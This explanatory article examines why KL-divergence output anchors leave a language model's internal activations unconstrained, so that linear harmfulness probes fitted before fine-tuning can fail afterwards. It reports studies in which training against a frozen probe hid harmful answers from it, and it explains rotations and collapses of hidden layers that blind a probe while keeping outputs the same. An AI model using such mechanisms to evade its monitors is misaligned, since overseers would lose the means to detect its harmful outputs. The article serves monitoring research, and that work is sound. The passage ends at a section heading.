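# What an output-distribution anchor leaves unconstrained inside a network

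## What an output anchor is and what it is meant to hold in place

A large language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large amount of text. Further rounds of training turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests or carries out long tasks with tools. Each later round can damage what the model learned in earlier ones. A common safeguard is an output anchor, which penalises the model during training whenever its next-token probabilities depart from those of a frozen copy, called the reference model. This copy is usually taken just before the new round begins.

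Output anchors are meant to preserve a model's behaviour during training. Developers now also care about what happens inside the model, because simple detectors can identify concepts such as harmfulness or deception from the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. A detector fitted before training is of little use afterwards if those numbers have changed. They can change even when the outputs still match the reference model, because the anchor constrains only the outputs.

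### Reading harmfulness from a model's activations

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token of its input into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations, and the whole vector $h$ is that layer's representation of the text so far. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication converts $h$ into logits, one score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

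$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With only two tokens and logits of 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Many concepts correspond to fairly simple patterns in a network's activations. Subtracting the average activations over a set of harmless answers from the average over a set of harmful ones gives an estimate of a concept direction, a line in activation space along which the two kinds of text differ. A probe is a small classifier built on the same idea. A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$ and flags the text when the score is positive. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the weights $w$ need not point along the difference of averages, since another direction may separate the examples better.

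Probes take little data and computation to build. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, reading only layer 19 of each of two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. Commercial developers build probes too. Anthropic trained linear probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 to flag harmful exchanges, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*.

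Suppose a developer has a harmfulness probe that works well and is about to train the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer could subtract the probe's score from the reward and also use the probe to monitor the finished model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) raise the concern that, by Goodhart's law, a monitor that becomes a training target may stop being reliable.

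One precaution is to compute the reward on a frozen model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards*, where they trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. Their reward probes ran on the activations of the frozen base model as it processed text from the model in training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a similar set-up to train a generator of practice tasks, explains that the model in training cannot raise the reward by shifting its own activations, because the reward depends only on the text and the frozen network.

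This protects the reward, but the developer also needs a way to monitor the finished model. One option is to keep the frozen copy and run every text through it. That requires running a second model, and the probe then reads how the old network represents the text, so it may miss whatever is peculiar to the new one. The developer can instead apply the probe to the trained model's own activations, but only if the probe still works on them. Prasad and colleagues expect that it will, because the trained model and the base model share an initial state. An output anchor seems like a natural way to support that expectation.

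### KL divergence on two tokens

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by $P$. It is zero when the distributions agree on every token and positive otherwise.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1; after some training the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms and the reference model first,

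$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

The KL divergence is 0.311 when the trained model comes first. This order is called reverse KL, while forward KL puts the reference model first and generally gives a different value.

Forward and reverse KL differ more when one model nearly rules out a token. If the reference model splits evenly between "yes" and "no" and the trained model gives "yes" probability 0.99, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is only 0.64. If instead the reference model gives "yes" probability 0.99 and the trained model splits evenly, forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the general intuition that forward KL heavily penalizes a model for lowering the probability of outputs that were likely under the reference model, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it for putting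 probability on outputs to which the reference model gave almost none.

Only output probabilities go into either sum. The vector $h$ that gave rise to them appears nowhere.

### A fixed pool of texts, or the model's own samples

A fixed-pool anchor uses forward KL on texts chosen in advance, the anchor data $D$. Each item is a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, and the penalty compares the two models' next-token distributions at every position $t$ of the answer:

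$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss for the new training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the anchor. (Some implementations average over positions instead of summing, which is equivalent to rescaling $\beta$ if all answers have the same length.) Libon and colleagues used this form in their harmfulness runs, with a pool of 1,000 benign instruction-following exchanges whose reference answers came from a public dataset. Each training step drew 16 exchanges, so a run of 50 steps computed the penalty on at most 800 of them. They set $\beta$ to 16 for Mistral 7B and to 4 for a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse they had removed. In a separate honesty experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, they filled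 the pool with the model's own answers from before the new training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the other order of KL and different texts. In RLHF a reward model, trained on human comparisons between answers, scores whatever the language model generates, and training pushes that score up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective, in which $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $r$ the reward:

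$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big( r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The prompts $x$ come from a dataset, but the current model generates the answers $y$, which makes them on-policy. Rather than sum over all possible answers, implementations often estimate the penalty one token at a time from the sampled token, as $\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t))$, with both probabilities conditional on the preceding text. In the example of 0.9/0.1 against 0.6/0.4, a sampled "no" contributes $\ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$ and a sampled "yes" contributes $\ln(0.6/0.9) = -0.41$. Single terms can be negative, but their average under the trained model is again 0.311.

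Under this penalty, even a perfectly trained model differs from the reference wherever rewards differ, and $\beta$ sets how far a given difference in reward moves it. Lambert derives the best policy for the objective, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. If "no" earns a reward of 1, "yes" earns 0 and $\beta$ is about 0.56, the best policy gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4. The fixed-pool penalty can reach zero on the pool while the model changes as much as the task requires elsewhere, which is usually why the developer picked a pool away from the task.

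### What these penalties were designed to prevent

Researchers first applied a KL penalty on generated text to dialogue agents, well before large language models were popular, and according to Lambert it soon became a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained models. As of 2026, most implementations of RLHF include it. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised hard enough against it produces answers that score well for bad reasons. The symptoms Lambert lists are repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the same reasons for this common practice, namely stability, fluency and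 less reward hacking.

The fixed-pool form has a less clear history. Lambert places forward KL close to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. OpenAI used a similar method for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, mixing ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning because the model had got worse at public language benchmarks. Raising the probability of fixed texts amounts to minimising forward KL to the source of those texts, up to a constant. A fixed-pool anchor replaces that source with the reference model's full next-token distribution. The purpose is to prevent forgetting, and Libon and colleagues say their own anchor is there to preserve the model's existing capabilities.

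Developers also use output anchors to try to preserve safety behaviour. According to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), fixed KL penalties are the most common static defence against fine-tuning that erodes a model's safeguards, but a weak penalty fails when the training data are adversarial, and a strong one interferes with the task.

There is decent evidence that KL divergence tracks forgetting. Lambert reports experiments in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned models in several ways and measured the KL divergence from the initial model only on the new task's inputs. The divergence still correlated very strongly with the loss of performance on earlier tasks ($R^2 = 0.96$), so a comparison on one set of texts can be informative about behaviour on others. But task performance is a property of outputs, as are fluency, benchmark scores and refusals. None of these uses required anyone to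 show that activations stayed the same.

### Outputs on the pool, outputs everywhere, and representations

A developer who says that an anchor "keeps the model close" could mean that the trained model's probabilities match the reference model's on the anchor data, that they match on every possible context, or that the same text produces the same activations in both models at the layer where the probe sits. The penalty measures only the first. Agreement on the anchor data doesn't guarantee agreement on other contexts, and even matching probabilities on every context wouldn't guarantee matching activations. The outputs could also differ if the representation at layer 19 stayed the same, because the layers above it can change.

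Monitoring depends on whether the original probe, fitted on the reference model, still works when the developer applies it unchanged. The probe can still work without a perfect match. In one of the runs by Fel and colleagues, the difference-of-averages direction for harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe lost very little accuracy.

The harmfulness experiments show that this hope can fail badly even with an anchor in place. Libon and colleagues trained models against a frozen probe by backpropagating through the probe's score to update the model's weights. The probe's loss fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful. The harm score, an automatic grade from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the probe's decision boundary, so the probe no longer flagged the harmful ones.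 The activations still encoded the difference, since a new probe trained on them separated the two classes about as well as a probe had before the training.

Gradients through the probe are a harsher test than a reward, because they act directly on the activations that the probe reads. Fel and colleagues reused the same data and the same kind of anchor to compare the two. They scored the original probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. With gradients through the probe, AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, and it reached 0.30 in a longer run on Mistral. This damage went beyond the uniform shift of all activations that Libon and colleagues describe, because such a shift cannot change a ranking. When the same probe's score was used only as a reward, AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

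These results come from single runs per setting. They are encouraging for developers who stick to rewards, but less encouraging about the anchor. The anchor was present on both routes and did not preserve the probe on one of them. Because the comparison keeps the anchor constant, these figures can't show how much it helped on the other. The reward route can also do more damage than it did here. When Fel and colleagues used internal scores to discourage Qwen3.5-9B from looking at a forbidden answer file, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, even without any gradient through the score. A refitted probe recovered 0.97 or better.

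One gap between what an output anchor measures and what the probe needs is that different internals can produce the same outputs. The penalty constrains activations only through the probabilities they produce, so the network's activations can change in any way that leaves those probabilities the same. Theorists have also proved that two models with a small but nonzero KL divergence between them need not resemble each other even in their last layers.

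The other gap is in contexts that the penalty never compares. A harmfulness probe has to fire on harmful answers, but a pool of benign exchanges contains none. If the penalty is computed on the model's own samples, harmful answers drop out of the comparison as training makes them rare. Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks makes this worse, since one episode can run to thousands of tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results, and the per-token penalties add up over the episode. A pool of short chat exchanges contains nothing like the two-hundredth step of such an episode.

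## Internal changes that leave every output the same

An output anchor can keep a model's probabilities fixed on every possible text and still leave the original probe useless. Even a layer with only two hidden units can represent a quantity along different directions without changing the outputs, as long as the next layer's weights are adjusted to match.

### Two hidden units

A simple example is a network with two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which have mean zero and equal variance. The hidden layer copies them, so $h = (x_1, x_2)$, and the output adds them with weights $(1, 1)$. This output is the logit for "yes", and the logit for "no" is always 0, so two versions of the network with the same output also have the same probabilities. The concept of interest is $x_1$, which the probe $(1, 0)$ recovers perfectly from $h$.

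Now rotate the hidden layer by 90 degrees, so that $h' = (-x_2, x_1)$. With the old output weights the network would compute $x_1 - x_2$, so change them to $(-1, 1)$:

$$(-1)(-x_2) + (1)(x_1) = x_1 + x_2$$

The output is the same for every input, and the KL divergence from the reference model is exactly zero. The original probe now reads $-x_2$, which has no correlation with $x_1$. Refitting the probe gives $(0, 1)$, which recovers $x_1$ perfectly. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the original probe's reading has a correlation of $\cos\theta$ with the concept. This is 0.5 at 60 degrees and $-1$ at 180 degrees, where the probe classifies every case incorrectly.

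A different change is to replace the hidden layer with $h'' = (x_1 + x_2, 0)$. The output is again $x_1 + x_2$, this time without any correction to the output weights. But the inputs $(3, -1)$ and $(0, 2)$ now both produce the activations $(2, 0)$, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. The best linear reading of $x_1$ is a multiple of $x_1 + x_2$. If each input has variance $\sigma^2$, its correlation with $x_1$ is

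$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,\, x_1 + x_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1 + x_2)}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

If the inputs are normally distributed and the probe only has to classify whether $x_1$ is positive, it will be right 75% of the time.

The rotation relocates the concept but leaves the hidden layer linearly equivalent to the original, meaning that one invertible matrix turns the rotated layer back into the original for all inputs. No such matrix exists for the collapsed layer, which has lost part of the concept. A developer can repair a relocation by refitting the probe on some labelled examples, but refitting can't recover lost information. Refitting worked in the harmfulness runs of Libon and colleagues, so the training there had mostly relocated the concept.

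The original probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the rotation or the collapse has happened. The probe does worse after the rotation, which preserved all the information, than after the collapse, where its correlation with $x_1$ is still 0.71.

Some changes fall in between, leaving information recoverable in principle but hard to read in practice. Let $h_t = (x_1 + t x_2,\ (1-t) x_2)$, and let $t$ rise from 0 to 1. The output is $x_1 + x_2$ for every $t$. For any $t$ below 1, a refitted probe can recover $x_1$ exactly, but at $t = 0.99$ it has to subtract 99 times the second unit from the first, so a little noise in the second unit would make the estimate unreliable.

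The collapse is possible only because no output depends on $x_1$ separately from $x_2$. If the network also had to output $x_1 - x_2$, the two outputs together would determine $x_1$, so the hidden layer would have to preserve $x_1$. The rotation would still leave the outputs unchanged, since adjusting both sets of output weights would undo it. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, and under certain conditions these determine its last layer up to a linear transformation.

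Researchers have disagreed about which linear changes to a representation should count as leaving it the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews the dispute. Raghu and colleagues wanted similarity measures to be unaffected by any invertible linear change, because the next linear layer could reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to such changes, so two networks with equal outputs may learn differently from then on. They preferred measures that are unaffected only by rotations and reflections. Even a rotation matters to a developer with a fixed probe, because the probe still reads the old directions.

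### Neurons and attention heads

A transformer allows many changes like the rotation. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey functional symmetries, their term for weight changes that preserve a network's output on every input. A large network inherits the symmetries of all its parts.

The main parts of a transformer are attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Both kinds of block read from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. A probe on a layer's activations usually reads this stream.

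A feed-forward block multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the block's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the block's output the same, but if one of them is neuron 512, a detector tied to that position would then measure something else. If the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the output the same.

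Some models use gated blocks, in which each neuron is the product of two numbers and only one of them passes through the nonlinear function. Scaling the other number and undoing the scaling in the next layer's weights leaves the output the same, whatever the function is. A general rotation of the neurons can't be undone this way, with or without gating, because the function acts on each neuron separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses these symmetries to store models at lower numerical precision, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb such a rotation.

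Attention heads allow further changes that leave every output the same. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much one position draws on another, and an output matrix maps the weighted sum of the values back to the residual stream. The values affect the rest of the network only through this matrix, so one can multiply them by any invertible matrix and build its inverse into the output matrix. Queries and keys matter only through their dot products, so a change to the keys can cancel a change to the queries. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the outputs unchanged.

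Many current models limit the freedom in queries and keys by using rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position in the text. The score for two tokens becomes $q^\top R\, k$, where the rotation $R$ depends on the distance between them. If $q$ becomes $Aq$ and $k$ becomes $Bk$, the scores stay the same only if $A^\top R B = R$ at every distance. At distance zero $R$ is the identity, so $B$ must be the inverse of $A^\top$, which means $A^\top$ must commute with $R$ at every other distance.

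This restriction is severe because $R$ rotates many separate planes at different speeds. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) shows that it allows only one rotation and one rescaling in each plane. For a head with 128 dimensions, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The values still have all 16,384 free numbers, but heads that share one set of keys and values must also share the change.

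For a single attention layer, the list is complete except when the weights are degenerate. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proved this for layers without rotary encoding, and Tran and colleagues extended the result to layers with it. Other parts of a network can have further symmetries, such as the hidden ones Zhao and colleagues describe in ReLU networks. For example, if a neuron never fires, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output, as long as it still never fires.

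All of these changes stay inside a block. They would break a probe that reads individual neurons or the values in a head, but the block still adds the same vector to the residual stream, so a probe on the stream gives the same reading.

### Rotating the residual stream

The two-unit rotation has a counterpart that does reach the stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, developed it in order to compress language models. Choose a rotation matrix $Q$ and apply it to every token's embedding, the vector with which the stream begins. Each block then has to undo the rotation when it reads from the stream and apply it to whatever it adds, and the final matrix has to undo it before computing logits:

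$$e \to Qe, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}} Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to Q W_{\text{out}}, \qquad W_{\text{head}} \to W_{\text{head}} Q^\top$$

The rotation must also apply to any constant vector that a block adds to the stream. The architecture stays the same, and only the weight values change.

The normalisation step before each block still allows these rotations. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the stream vector by its length, up to a constant. Rotation preserves length, so normalising a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating a normalised one. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which doesn't commute with a rotation, but the gains can first be folded into the next weight matrix without changing the output. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026)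 points out, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Rotations that leave that direction in place still work, and Ashkboos and colleagues make the others work by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights.

A stream with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent ways to rotate. After a random rotation, the cosine between a concept's old and new directions is typically around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The original probe would detect almost none of the concept's signal, but a probe refitted after the rotation would work as well as the original did before it.

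Rescaling the whole stream also leaves the outputs unchanged, because RMSNorm divides the scale out. If the stream doubles, the probe's score changes from $w \cdot h + b$ to $2\,w \cdot h + b$. The probe still ranks texts in the same order, but its threshold is now wrong.

The rotation has to be the same at every layer, because each block adds its result to what is already in the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block, so they had to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the stream past the block. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so this symmetry cannot rotate layer 19 without also rotating the embeddings. A block could approximate the missing matrix by adding the difference between the old vector and the rotated one, but it would have to compute this difference with its existing neurons and heads, in addition to its usual computation.

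SliceGPT follows the rotation with a step that resembles the collapse. It rotates the stream to line up with the directions of greatest variance, then deletes the directions that vary least. This changes the outputs slightly. With 25% slicing, OPT 66B, an open language model from 2022, kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks, and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.33 to 9.68. A probe could compensate exactly for the rotation, but it could not recover a concept that the model had encoded mainly in the deleted directions.

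### Which requirements tie a representation to the task

A developer wants a model to generalise and tolerate noise as well as give correct outputs on the training data, and these extra requirements might exclude the stranger internal arrangements. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) examine whether they do in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2 W_1 x$ with no nonlinear function in between. These networks are simple enough that one can write down every optimal solution.

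These solutions allow almost any pattern of hidden activations. In one example, the network has to place items in a hierarchy, and Braun and colleagues choose an optimal solution in which the items' hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. They also take a random walk through the optimal solutions. The network's output remains optimal, but a linear decoder fitted to the hidden activations at the start soon stops working.

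Good generalisation doesn't help. For any second dataset, the solutions with the lowest error on it still include ones whose hidden layers are unrelated to the task. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't help either. With noise of variance $\sigma_x^2$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\, \lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert^2 + c$$

where $c$ does not depend on the noise and the double bars with a square mean the sum of squared entries. Only the product $W_2 W_1$ appears, and the product is the function the network computes. Any requirement of this kind treats two networks with the same function alike. An output anchor is also a requirement on the function alone, so adding anchor data cannot distinguish the original two-unit network from the rotated one.

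Robustness to noise in the weights is different. If $X$ holds the training inputs, then under suitably scaled noise the expected loss grows with

$$\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$$

which is the total size of the hidden activations plus the size of the output weights. The networks that minimise it have hidden layers whose pattern of similarities between inputs follows from the task alone.

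This is less useful for monitoring than it sounds, because the task may not need the concept. Suppose each input to the two-unit network has variance 1. The average squared length of $h$ is then 2, and so is the squared length of the output weights $(1, 1)$, for a total score of 4. The rotated network also scores 4. The collapsed network scores 3, because its output weights can shrink to $(1, 0)$ while its activations still have an average squared length of 2. The rotated network, which only relocates the concept, is therefore as robust to weight noise as the original, and the collapsed network, which has lost part of the concept, is more robust than either.

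Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, gives the same totals in this example. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear networks, the solutions with the smallest weights keep only what the task needs and determine it only up to a rotation.

The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They pushed the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted label on the training set the same. This is a weaker condition than an output anchor imposes, because the probabilities behind those labels could still change. But exact symmetries, such as rescaling or duplicating neurons, could also produce a hidden layer whose similarities no longer followed the task. Adding noise to the weights usually degraded these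 altered networks faster than the originals.

### Whether training would make these changes

These results concern which networks exist. Braun and colleagues say they do not address how training would reach any of these networks. An output anchor gives two networks with identical outputs the same penalty, so it neither resists nor causes a change from one to the other.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a function stays constant along some continuous change of the weights, its gradient is perpendicular to the direction of that change. This holds for the anchor's penalty at any strength $\beta$ and for a task loss that depends only on outputs.

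Rotating the two-unit network changes a probe's score but leaves the penalty at zero, so a gradient through the probe can move the network in exactly the direction that the anchor leaves unconstrained. By contrast, when reinforcement learning uses the score only as a reward, the usual update multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled text. Log-probabilities are outputs, so these gradients have no component along a symmetry, even if the reward came from the trained model's own activations.

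This fits Fel and colleagues' finding that gradients through a probe damaged the probe far more than rewards did. It can't fully explain that finding, because their training also changed the outputs.

Real training does not follow gradients exactly, and this allows some movement along symmetries. In the simplest case the output does not depend on the length of a weight vector $\theta$, so the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $\theta$. After a step of size $\eta$, the squared length is

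$$\lVert \theta - \eta g \rVert^2 = \lVert \theta \rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

so every step makes the vector slightly longer. The common optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, and the resulting step is generally not perpendicular to the symmetry at all. Weight decay acts on the weights directly, regardless of outputs. Its effect in a short run is small. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the widely used AdamW optimiser shrinks each weight by one part in a million per step, which comes to about 0.1% over 1,000 steps.

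Noise from the random choice of training examples also moves the weights, sometimes systematically. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that, for a family of symmetries that includes rescaling, this noise drives the weights towards one particular point among the equivalent ones.

Noise can also keep a representation moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) reports that, in a small model of the olfactory system, representations of stimuli continue to drift after training is complete, with no measurable change in performance. This is direct evidence that training can move a representation without changing the outputs, but the network is tiny and had already trained for about 220,000 steps, whereas the harmfulness runs with an output anchor lasted as few as 50.

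Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) argue in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* that rotations inside attention heads affect how well some optimisers work, even though these rotations don't change the loss. They count 580,608 such directions in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. A probe on the residual stream would still not detect movement along them.

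Rotating the stream itself would be much harder for training to achieve, because the embeddings, every block's input and output weights and the final matrix would all have to change together, and nothing in the loss would coordinate those changes. If the developer freezes the embeddings, the rotation becomes impossible. The embeddings of a 32,000-token vocabulary normally span all the dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional stream, so any rotation would move some of them.

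Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, imposes a related limit. It restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few dimensions, often 8 to 64, whereas a general rotation of the stream changes thousands. This limit alone would allow a rotation within a single plane, which changes only two dimensions but could still move one concept direction. However, LoRA usually leaves the embeddings frozen, which rules out that rotation too.

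Freezing the embeddings still leaves some output-preserving changes possible. The two-unit collapse, which was not a symmetry of this kind, needed new weights only in the layer that produced $h$. Later blocks in a transformer could similarly compensate for a change at layer 19, exactly or approximately. Zhao and colleagues also give examples of transformations that preserve a network's output on one batch of data but change it on other inputs. An anchor computed on that batch would not penalise them.

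Fine-tuning, however, starts from the reference model's weights and moves in small steps, which are very unlikely to add up to a swap of two neurons. They can more easily produce a gradual change, but a loss on outputs doesn't push training toward a change that leaves the outputs the same. In practice, then, how far a representation moves depends mainly on what the new task changes near the starting weights.

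## How far matching outputs fixes the last layer

A network has much less freedom at its last layer than in the layers below. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's activations, and a language model has many more tokens than that layer has dimensions. Under a mild condition, two models with the same outputs on every text therefore have linearly equivalent last layers. But an output anchor never achieves an exact match, and two models with a tiny KL divergence between them can have last layers that no linear map relates.

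### What an exact match determines

The theory covers models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation, a vector of $m$ numbers. In a transformer, this is the residual stream after the final normalisation. Each token $y$ has a fixed unembedding vector $g(y)$, which is one row of the matrix that produces the logits. The theory doesn't depend on how the network computes $f(x)$, so it can compare models with different architectures if they share a vocabulary and the dimension $m$.

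The mild condition, called diversity, requires the vectors $f(x)$ to span all $m$ dimensions, and the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ from some fixed token $y_0$ to span them too. Only differences between unembeddings matter, because adding the same vector to every unembedding shifts all the logits of a context equally, and the softmax cancels that shift. Diversity needs at least $m + 1$ tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and only on the order of a thousand dimensions, so it satisfies diversity easily.

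Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed in 2021 that if two models of this form have equal outputs and one of them satisfies diversity, their last layers are linearly equivalent. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give a full proof, which is short. Dividing $p(y \mid x)$ by $p(y_0 \mid x)$ cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

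If a trained model with $f'$ and $g'$ has the same probabilities, the right-hand side must have the same value for that model. Diversity guarantees $m$ tokens whose differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent. Let these differences be the columns of a matrix $L$, and let the trained model's differences for the same tokens be the columns of $L'$. Then

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x) = A f'(x) \quad \text{with} \quad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top$$

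The matrix $A$ is the same for every context. It is invertible because $f(x)$ takes $m$ linearly independent values, which a matrix of rank below $m$ could not produce.

The two-unit network with logits $x_1 + x_2$ for "yes" and 0 for "no" fails the diversity condition because its only difference of unembeddings, $(1, 1)$, spans a line rather than the plane. Its hidden layer could therefore collapse without changing the outputs.

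### Directions that no token reads

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to models without diversity and to pairs of models with different numbers of dimensions. $f(x)$ affects the outputs only through its dot products with the differences of unembeddings, so a component of $f(x)$ perpendicular to all of these differences has no effect. They project the representations onto the subspace that affects the outputs, and call its dimension the model's effective complexity. Two models with equal outputs have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map relates their projected representations.

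Outside that subspace, the two models can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. The "yes"/"no" network has an effective complexity of 1. Its outputs determine $x_1 + x_2$ but leave $x_1 - x_2$ unconstrained.

In a trained language model, every direction in the final residual stream probably affects some token's logit, but some directions may well affect the logits only weakly. The residual stream carries information forward from earlier layers whether or not it matters for the next token. If a concept is represented mostly along a direction with a weak effect, large changes to it barely change the logits.

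In many language models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so either all linearly equivalent models have this property or none do. In *All or None*, Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several linear properties are shared by all models with equal outputs or by none of them, even when diversity fails.

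One of these properties concerns probing. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to various texts, and the model's most likely next token is "yes" for some and "no" for others. If a linear probe can separate the two groups by their representations before the question, then under those conditions a linear probe can also separate them in every other model with the same outputs.

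### Why a linear map can still break the original probe

These results are about whether some linear probe exists, whereas the original probe has particular weights. If $f(x) = A f'(x)$, the original score can be rewritten as

$$w \cdot f(x) + b = (A^\top w)\cdot f'(x) + b$$

A probe with weights $A^\top w$ therefore gives exactly the old scores on the trained model. The original weights $w$ give different scores, and because $A$ can be any invertible matrix, these may be unrelated to the concept, as in the two-unit network rotated by 90 degrees.

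With an exact match, the developer wouldn't even need labelled examples to repair the probe, because $A$ depends only on the two unembedding matrices. If training leaves the unembedding matrix frozen, as LoRA usually does, then $L' = L$ and $A$ is the identity. The last-layer representation is then exactly the same in both models, and the original probe works unchanged. This also holds one context at a time, so an exact match on the anchor data would fix the last layer on the anchor data. (A probe that reads the stream just before the final normalisation could still find it rescaled.)

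This is the strongest guarantee that matching outputs can give, but it needs the match to be exact.

### Nearly equal outputs with unrelated last layers

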